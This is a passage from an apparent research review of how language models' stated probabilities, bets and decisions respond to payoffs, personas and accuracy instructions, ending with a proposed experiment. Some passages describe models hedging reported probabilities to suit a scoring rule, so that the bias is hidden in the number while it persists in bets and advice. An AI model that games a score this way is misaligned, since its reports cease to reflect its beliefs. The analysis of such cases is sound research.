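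In the control condition, the models only predicted success or failure. In the other condition, they started with 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency, LLMCoin, and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction. They gained the stake if the prediction was correct and lost it if it was wrong, so the payoff depended on accuracy, but the models chose its size. The total staked in a round could not exceed the current balance.

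With stakes, the predictions were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.1% without. Each condition had only nine runs, and a difference this large could easily be chance (p = .089). Larger bets were clearly more accurate:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 39,999 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

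Todasco reads this as a clean signal of confidence, but whether it is one depends partly on what the rules reward. If a prediction has probability q of being right, each coin staked on it earns 2q − 1 coins on average, so any prediction more likely to be right than wrong is worth betting on. But a model makes 150 predictions per round and can afford only ten maximum bets in the first round. To maximize its expected balance, as the prompt asks, it should put about 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions and one coin on each of the others. Under this strategy, a stake shows only whether a prediction is among the surest, and a prediction that the model considers 95% likely to be right could get one coin.

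Only 3% of the models' bets reached 40,000 coins. Going bankrupt would have ended the run, which gives a cautious player some reason to spread the money, but the bet sizes the models chose earned no more than an even spread would have. If they had made the same predictions but divided their whole balance equally among all 150 in every round, they would have finished with about 7.0 million coins on average instead of 6.7 million. Qwen beat the even spread in all three of its runs, and Grok fell short in all three. Some of the shortfall may come from coins that the models left unstaked.

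The growing balance also makes the table harder to interpret. Spreading the balance evenly would have put about 6,700 coins on each bet in the first round, when 75% of predictions were right, and about 28,000 in the last, when 87% were. Even a model that could not tell which of its predictions were safest would therefore have been right more often on its large bets than on its small ones. This could explain much of the difference between the two middle rows. Comparing large and small bets within the same round would remove the problem.

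It cannot explain the largest bets, since accuracy did not come near 99% in any round. Those bets do seem to reflect belief, though perhaps a fairly crude one. Four of the six models were strong, and together they correctly answered 97% of the questions with numerical answers. Betting heavily on a strong model whenever the answer was a number would have done almost as well as the 170 largest bets.

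Accuracy rose by 12.0 percentage points from the first round to the last with stakes and by 2.9 points without, but nearly half of this difference arose because the runs with stakes started lower. The apparent learning also fits a crude rule of always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones. This rule would have been right 86% of the time, more than either condition achieved overall. Four of the nine runs with stakes had the same accuracy in the last round, 89.3%, which might happen if they had all settled on this rule.

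The control condition did not ask for a confidence rating, so the experiment cannot show that betting reveals more than asking would. The prompts also differed in how they addressed the model, one as a careful forecaster and the other as an expert gambler who hoped to earn a lot. A third condition that asked for a probability with each prediction, without coins, would show whether betting reveals more than a stated probability does.

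### Stake size as a habit

When the probabilities are known, differences in belief can hardly explain differences in stakes. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models a game with ten boxes, each red or blue, one of which hid a coin. The player saw how many boxes were each colour, chose a colour, and bet between 5% and 95% of their points at even odds.

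The models almost always chose the more common colour, but their stakes changed little with the odds. The reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of their points whether six or nine boxes had the chosen colour. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet under 30%, though somewhat more when the odds were very good. People bet about 25% at first and considerably more as the odds improved. Always betting the maximum earns the most points on average, so the reasoning models played almost optimally by that standard. Because this strategy uses the same stake whatever the odds, their bets gave almost no information about the probability.

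Newer models also differ widely in how much they bet. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, asked four assistants for probabilities and a bet of up to $100 in virtual money on each of the tournament's 104 matches. The assistants favoured the same result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities were about equally accurate. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro staked $84 on average when it bet, and Claude Opus 4.8 staked $21. Judged by stakes alone, Gemini would seem far more confident of the results.

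Within each model, the correlation between stake and stated confidence ranged from 0.85 for Grok to −0.20 for Claude. The negative figure is not necessarily a contradiction, because Claude bet more on unlikely results that it considered underpriced. At bookmakers' odds, a good bet depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the price. (Claude's judgment of that gap was poor, and it lost 18% of what it staked.)

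Recent wins and losses can also affect stakes. In Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, six models played a slot machine with a constant 30% chance of winning. When they could choose their bets, the share of their money they staked rose by an average of 58% after a loss, compared with 10% when every bet was $10. The measure counts decreases as zero, which exaggerates the rise. The experiment did not ask the models for probabilities, so it cannot rule out that they wrongly thought a win was due.

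In Studer, Limbrick-Oldfield and Clark (2014), *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, one group of people bet on the colour at roulette and a separate group rated their confidence. Bets rose during losing streaks, but confidence ratings did not change reliably with the length of a streak. The amount at risk also affects betting. In Fleming and Dolan (2010), *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, 13 people judged whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word, then bet either 50p or a higher amount. As the higher amount rose from £1 to £10, they chose it less often after correct answers, although they were just as good at recognizing the words.

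### When the bet and the number disagree

Suppose a model gives a bridge a 60% chance of reopening, then declines a bet that gains 2 points if it reopens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Declining maximizes expected points only if the chance of reopening is below about 33%. The refusal could mean that the model's real estimate is that low, but it could equally come from an aversion to losses, a reluctance to recommend gambling or a mistake in the arithmetic.

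A model's stated confidence may partly measure how ready it is to stand by its answer, so it may not be a pure estimate either. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for their confidence in an answer and later had them choose between giving that answer to a user and saying "I don't know". In four models that do not reason before answering, stated confidence predicted this choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options were better at predicting correctness. Yamin and colleagues compared diagnoses with stated probabilities and found that actions can also contain information that the stated number lacks.

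Pal and colleagues also consider it plausible that models have no fixed confidence behind all their decisions. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's probabilities and decisions usually predicted each other better when both followed the same piece of written reasoning than when each followed a different one. If the 60% and the refusal come from separate conversations, the model may have reasoned to a different view of the bridge in each.

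An experimenter can test some of these explanations with bets on known odds. Suppose a model declines a gain of 2 on a draw from an urn until 50% of the balls are winners. Its cut-off is then 50% instead of 33%, so refusing the bet on the bridge would imply only a probability below 50%. That still conflicts with the stated 60%, so the next step would be to copy one piece of reasoning into two conversations, and ask for the probability in one and offer the bet in the other. If the stated probabilities and the bets still disagree over many events, the experimenter can use the outcomes to check which was the better forecast. The bets are more useful for predicting what the model will do with money, even if they are the worse forecast of the events.

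## Whether accuracy instructions remove a bias or hide it

A model's bets can disagree with its stated probabilities, so an instruction that corrects the probabilities may leave the bets as biased as before. Suppose a model gives the bridge an 80% chance of reopening when it plays the café owner, and 60% when it plays a ferry operator who profits from the closure. With a request for accuracy added to the prompt, the model gives 70% in both roles. The request has removed the bias if the model now also accepts the same bets, makes the same decisions and gives the same advice in both roles.

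An accuracy request has only relabelled the bias if the stated probability is no longer biased but the model, as the café owner, still orders extra stock and advises the neighbours to do the same. The same is true if the desirability effect shrinks only because every estimate has moved towards 50%. There was a similar doubt about people when partisans were paid for accurate answers, because the smaller gap between the parties did not show that anyone's beliefs had changed.

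### When every estimate moves towards 50%

In a hypothetical example, two events have true chances of 80% and 20%. Payoffs move a model's estimate of each up or down by 10 points. An instruction to be accurate then moves every estimate halfway to 50%.

| Payoff and instruction | Event with an 80% chance | Event with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable payoff, no instruction | 90% | 30% |
| Unfavourable payoff, no instruction | 70% | 10% |
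| Favourable payoff, with the instruction | 70% | 40% |
| Unfavourable payoff, with the instruction | 60% | 30% |

The desirability effect falls from 20 points to 10, but the gap between the two events also halves, from 60 points to 30, so the effect is still a third of the gap. The forecasts also become less accurate. Their mean squared distance from the true chances rises from 0.010 to 0.025, and the expected Brier score rises from 0.170 to 0.185. Doubling each estimate's distance from 50% would restore the original estimates, including the bias.

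An instruction that really halved the bias would give estimates of 85% and 75% for the first event and 25% and 15% for the second. The desirability effect would again be 10 points, but the mean squared distance would fall to 0.0025. The desirability effect alone doesn't distinguish these two results, so a study also needs to report how far apart the model's estimates are for likely and unlikely events, and preferably how accurate they are.

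### A stated score that made a model less accurate

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) found that this happened when they announced a scoring rule. The bias they studied concerned race, not payoffs. A model had to judge which of two urns a chip came from, helped by a participant who drew another chip and reported its colour. The model stated how likely the participant was to report truthfully. It was not told that the true figure was 80%. An answer of 50% would mean that the report carried no information.

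When the prompts differed only in how they described the participant, GPT-5.6 Luna, at high reasoning effort, answered exactly 50% for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave any other number, it rated the Black participants as slightly more trustworthy.

In another version, the prompt said that the stated reliability would be scored with a quadratic rule equivalent to the Brier score, but the model never learned whether a report was true. Luna, now at low effort, answered 50% in at least 97% of first rounds whatever the description, and stayed there for all twelve rounds. Without the scoring, its average was 81%. The difference between descriptions nearly disappeared, but only because the model now ignored everyone's reports. Under the announced rule, always answering 50% earns 0.75 per round, while always answering 80% would earn 0.84 on average.

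Luna may have answered 50% because it had no information about the participant. 50% is also the only answer with a guaranteed score, so it would suit a risk-averse forecaster. In a pilot, adding a warning that leaning towards 50% loses points moved the answer in one session from 50% to 100%, and the researchers dropped the warning. One session is weak evidence, but it suggests that small changes in how a score is described can affect answers more than the score itself does.

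Under the same scoring rule, Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger GPT-5.6 Terra also answered 50% in most sessions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave that answer in 10% to 27% of sessions, down from 50% to 90% without the rule. Claude Opus 5's answers hardly changed.

Two instructions without scores also backfired in Luna at low effort. A warning that participants' reports were not always accurate raised the share of 50% answers from 34% to 72% for Black participants and from 13% to 37% for white participants, widening the gap from 21 to 35 percentage points. When the instruction was to treat the description as irrelevant, between 63% and 93% of the answers for each group were 50%, even for participants with no description.

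The best results came when the model also learned after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below two percentage points in at least four of the five model configurations. The models that had started near 50% ended between 74% and 80%, close to the true figure. The bias seems to have been removed, since the estimates became equal and accurate together. But Arnold and colleagues had no condition that revealed the truth without scoring, so learning the truth may explain the whole improvement. The people who counted the dots in Engelmann and colleagues' experiment also had little bias left.

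### Warnings that name the bias

A prompt can also specify which bias the model should correct. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried this on GPT-5.4 as part of a study of 16 models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. Their measure, skew, is the success estimate minus the chance of success implied by the failure estimate. If a model estimates a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, the failure estimate implies a 60% chance of success, so the skew is 10 points. Skew was positive in 14 of the 16 models, which Cho and Koshiyama count as optimism.

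The skew does not isolate optimism, because it is the sum of the model's estimates for success and failure minus 100, which treats the two outcomes alike. A model that gives 80% for success and 20% for failure when the true chances are 60% and 40% is optimistic, but its skew is zero. In a pilot, GPT-5.4 averaged about 54% for success and 55.5% for failure. Its skew of about 10 therefore seems to reflect a tendency to give high numbers to whichever outcome the question names.

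The warning told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this and be as objective and accurate as possible. The mean estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%, a drop of 3.6 points before rounding. Cho and Koshiyama compare this drop with the 10-point skew and conclude that the warning offset about a third of the bias.

The warning lowered some of the model's estimates, but the change in the mean is not enough to establish whether it reduced optimism, and the paper does not report the skew under the warning. If the success and failure estimates both fell by 3.6 points, the skew fell by 7.2. If the success estimates fell and the failure estimates rose by the same amount, as the warning intended, the skew did not change. A skew of 10 implies an average of 55% across the two questions, so the mean of 49.5% apparently comes from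 a different selection of answers.

On 15 further questions that stated the odds, all the models repeated those odds, so the skew was zero. This agrees with the results from the plain urn prompts, where money did not change the estimates. A test of whether an instruction removes a bias should therefore use events whose odds the model has to judge, because otherwise there may be no bias to remove.

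A prompt can also shift judgments in one direction. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 327 research proposals that experts had already rated. With a standard prompt, the model identified 92.8% of the sound proposals but only 19.2% of the weak ones. With a prompt that the researchers call aggressive, it identified 17.2% of the sound proposals and 89.3% of the weak ones. The average of the two rates fell from 56% to 53%, so the model became harsher but no better at telling good proposals from bad.

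Naming a bias in the prompt sometimes helps. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), models judged other models' answers, and a prompt that described authority bias raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy on a test of that bias from 51.0% to 74.8%. Moving judgments towards the middle could not produce such a gain in correct answers. The result would be less impressive if the appeal to authority always supported the wrong answer, because a model could then score well by always rejecting the answer with that support.

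### Instructions against partisan reasoning

Assigned personas produced the clearest desirability effects in the sports scenarios, so it matters whether instructions can counter a persona's bias. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, gave eight models personas that differed in politics and other social attributes. The models then judged whether news headlines were true and interpreted numerical evidence, including figures on gun control. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to read the gun-control figures correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics.

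Dash and colleagues found that debiasing prompts did little to reduce these effects. That counts against expecting a sentence of good advice to cancel a persona's bias. It is weaker evidence about accuracy payoffs, because debiasing prompts in general range from requests for careful reasoning to warnings about prejudice, and a stated score might work where a warning fails. The tasks also had right and wrong answers instead of probabilities, so the results can't show whether probability estimates would move towards 50%.

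A request for accuracy is ambiguous when the model has a persona. The model could try to read the gun control figures accurately, or to accurately portray a partisan who misreads them.

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* included accuracy conditions, but they provide little evidence on whether accuracy instructions remove a bias. One of the four original studies encouraged accuracy by telling people they would have to justify their opinion of an energy law. In another, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, some people read a correction of misleading claims and others read the same correction with an accuracy prompt, so comparing the two groups would isolate the prompt's effect. The accuracy conditions in the other two studies only left out cues about party conflict and, in one case, personal importance.

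In the original energy study, the accuracy prompt did not change people's opinions. The replication compares models' and people's average opinions across all conditions and does not isolate the effect of either accuracy prompt on the models. These models had no personas and did not reproduce the human pattern, so there was little human-like bias for an accuracy prompt to remove. Every prompt also included a request to reason before answering, which may have made the request for a justification less distinct from the other conditions. And because the questions were about how strongly the model supported a policy, no answer was more accurate than another.

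### Asking for several estimates

Another approach changes how the model answers instead of telling it to be accurate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models either for one number or for five weighted estimates, which Jhang averaged. Jhang preregistered 45 tests of bias, covering anchoring, hindsight and similar effects but not payoffs. Not all of them tested whether the five-estimate format helped. Eleven of the 45 confirmed an effect in some direction, and only one of those effects was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as meaningful.

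That one effect was harmful. Jhang told the models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the answer should have been 100%. The average error of gpt-oss-120b was 10.7 percentage points larger with five estimates than with one. This may be partly because five estimates can average 100% only if all of them are 100%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4.2 points on the same test.

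The five-estimate format also weakened some reasonable responses. When an adviser who had studied someone's circumstances recommended an option, the models rightly rated that option as more likely to be the better one. The format reduced this effect in gpt-oss-120b and in Gemini 3.8 Flash at both reasoning settings. If a technique reduces a model's response to good evidence as much as its response to an irrelevant cue, it has made the model less responsive in general.

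In a later experiment, Jhang tested asking for weights separately from using them in the calculation. Asking for weights increased the error on probability problems by 2.75 points and the gap between estimates from equivalent positive and negative descriptions by 3.88 points. Using the weights instead of a plain average of the same five numbers changed each result by less than 0.1 points. The request had therefore changed the model's estimates. An accuracy instruction could do the same, so an experiment needs a control for the effect of adding any request.

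### Ignoring a payoff or never seeing it

A model told to disregard a payoff has to work out what it would have said without that information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do this poorly with facts about a user, such as the user's opinion. They did much better when they could send the question, without those facts, to another copy of themselves.

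Jhang's tests of hindsight suggest that the instruction could make a model overcorrect. The models learned how a situation had turned out, then had to set this aside and judge the outcome's likelihood from the situation alone. All four model configurations with a registered test of this gave the outcome a lower probability on average than when they had not learned it. The differences were mostly small and Jhang does not identify their cause, but overcorrection is plausible. A model that tries to ignore its café might similarly become too pessimistic about the bridge.

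Removing the payoff from the prompt is simpler when the user only wants a good forecast. An estimate from a fresh conversation that never mentions the café cannot be biased by it. That estimate also serves as a neutral baseline for judging any instruction.

### Finding a bias in decisions

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a calculation that would detect one form of relabelling. It compares the action a model takes with the action its stated probability implies and with the best action. This splits the loss from a bad decision into the part due to a wrong estimate and the part due to not acting on the estimate.

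Suppose the café owner can order extra stock. Ordering wastes $700 if the bridge stays closed, and not ordering loses $300 if it reopens, so ordering makes sense only if the chance of reopening is at least 70%. The true chance is 60%. Ordering then costs 0.4 × $700 = $280 on average and not ordering costs 0.6 × $300 = $180, so the owner loses an average of $100 more by ordering.

| Model's response | Loss from the estimate | Loss from not acting on it | Total loss |
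|---|---|---|---|
| States 80% and orders | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| States 60% but still orders | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| States 60% and does not order | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If an accuracy instruction moves the model from the first row to the second, its stated probability becomes perfectly accurate, but the café owner still loses the same amount of money. Moving the model to the third row would also remove the bias from the decision.

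A mismatch between estimate and action can have other causes. When Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability, the model chose the action it implied only 87% to 90% of the time with reasoning switched off, but did so reliably with medium reasoning effort. An experimenter should therefore look for decisions that change with the payoff, since mistakes in weighing the costs should be about as common whichever side the payoff favours.

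Sun and colleagues also trained models with applied rewards and found that rewarding accurate estimates did not necessarily improve decisions, while rewarding good decisions improved them without a matching improvement in the estimates. If training can improve one without the other, a sentence in a prompt may well do the same. Yamin and colleagues found that medical decisions contained information missing from the stated probabilities, which is another reason to measure both.

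### An experiment that could settle it

Apparently no published study has given a model a stake in an event, added different accuracy instructions and compared the effects on probabilities and decisions. Such an experiment would combine three payoffs with five instructions. The payoff would favour the event, favour its opposite or be absent. The prompt would contain one of the following:

- no instruction
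- a request to be accurate
- a stated Brier score
- a stated linear score, which uses the plain distance between estimate and outcome
- unrelated filler text as long as the scoring rules.

A scoring rule adds words as well as an incentive, and a longer prompt could weaken a payoff's influence by putting more text between the payoff and the question. The filler controls for this. The two scoring rules should have nearly identical wording, and neither should include a claim that honest answers score best. Testing several paraphrases of each instruction would show whether a result depends on one particular wording.

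For every combination, the experimenter would ask the model, in separate conversations, to state the probability, accept or decline bets at several odds, make a decision with stated costs, and advise a stranger. The events should be real and unresolved, with neutral estimates from 10% to 90%. As with the urn, the prompt should say that a coin toss decided which side the payoff favours. Half of the questions should ask about the bridge reopening and half about it staying closed, to cancel any tendency to give the named outcome a high probability. Some prompts should also contain real news about the repairs, because a good instruction would not change how the model responds to news.

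Different explanations predict different results:

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The desirability effect disappears from probabilities, bets, decisions and advice, and likely and unlikely events stay as far apart as before | The instruction removed the bias |
| The effect disappears from the probabilities but not from the bets, decisions or advice | The instruction relabelled the bias |
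| The effect, the gap between events and the response to news all shrink in proportion | The model became more cautious about everything |
| The filler reduces the effect as much as the instructions do | Extra text weakened the payoff's influence |
| The request for accuracy and both scoring rules have the same effect, and the filler has none | The model read all three as a call for care |
| The linear score pushes estimates to 0% and 100%, and the Brier score does not | The model followed the incentive |

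Comparing the two scoring rules is the clearest test, because only the linear one rewards reports of 0% or 100%. If both rules have the same effect, the model may still have tried to follow the incentive but misunderstood the linear rule. Asking the model in a separate conversation which report earns the most under each rule would help detect such a misunderstanding.

A model that does follow the linear rule reports 100% when its belief is above 50% and 0% when its belief is below 50%. If payoffs move its belief about a likely event between 70% and 90%, it reports 100% in both cases, so the desirability effect disappears from the reports while the belief remains biased. If payoffs move its belief about an even chance between 40% and 60%, the report jumps from 0% to 100%. Averaging such events together would produce a meaningless figure, so the analysis should treat events near 50% separately.

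Under the Brier score, a risk-averse model could hedge by lowering its stated probability of the profitable outcome, which could cancel the effect of wishful thinking. Asking the model to advise a stranger helps detect this, because the model earns nothing from the advice and so has no reason to hedge. If the advice still favours the profitable outcome when the stated probability does not, the bias has probably survived.

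The experiment need not be very large. In Yamin and colleagues' medical cases, repeated estimates from the same model typically had a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the change in the desirability effect between two instructions would have a standard deviation of about 20 points per event. About 125 events would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, though somewhat more would be needed if the true effect varies between events. Testing 125 events with 15 combinations and four kinds of response would take 7,500 replies from each model, before adding paraphrases, extra odds or news.

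A pilot should first find payoffs that shift the model's estimates without an accuracy instruction. If the experiment needs characters, such as a fan, to get an effect, it should ask for both the character's estimate and the model's own. An accuracy instruction might correct the model's own estimate but leave the fan's biased, because a fan would be biased.
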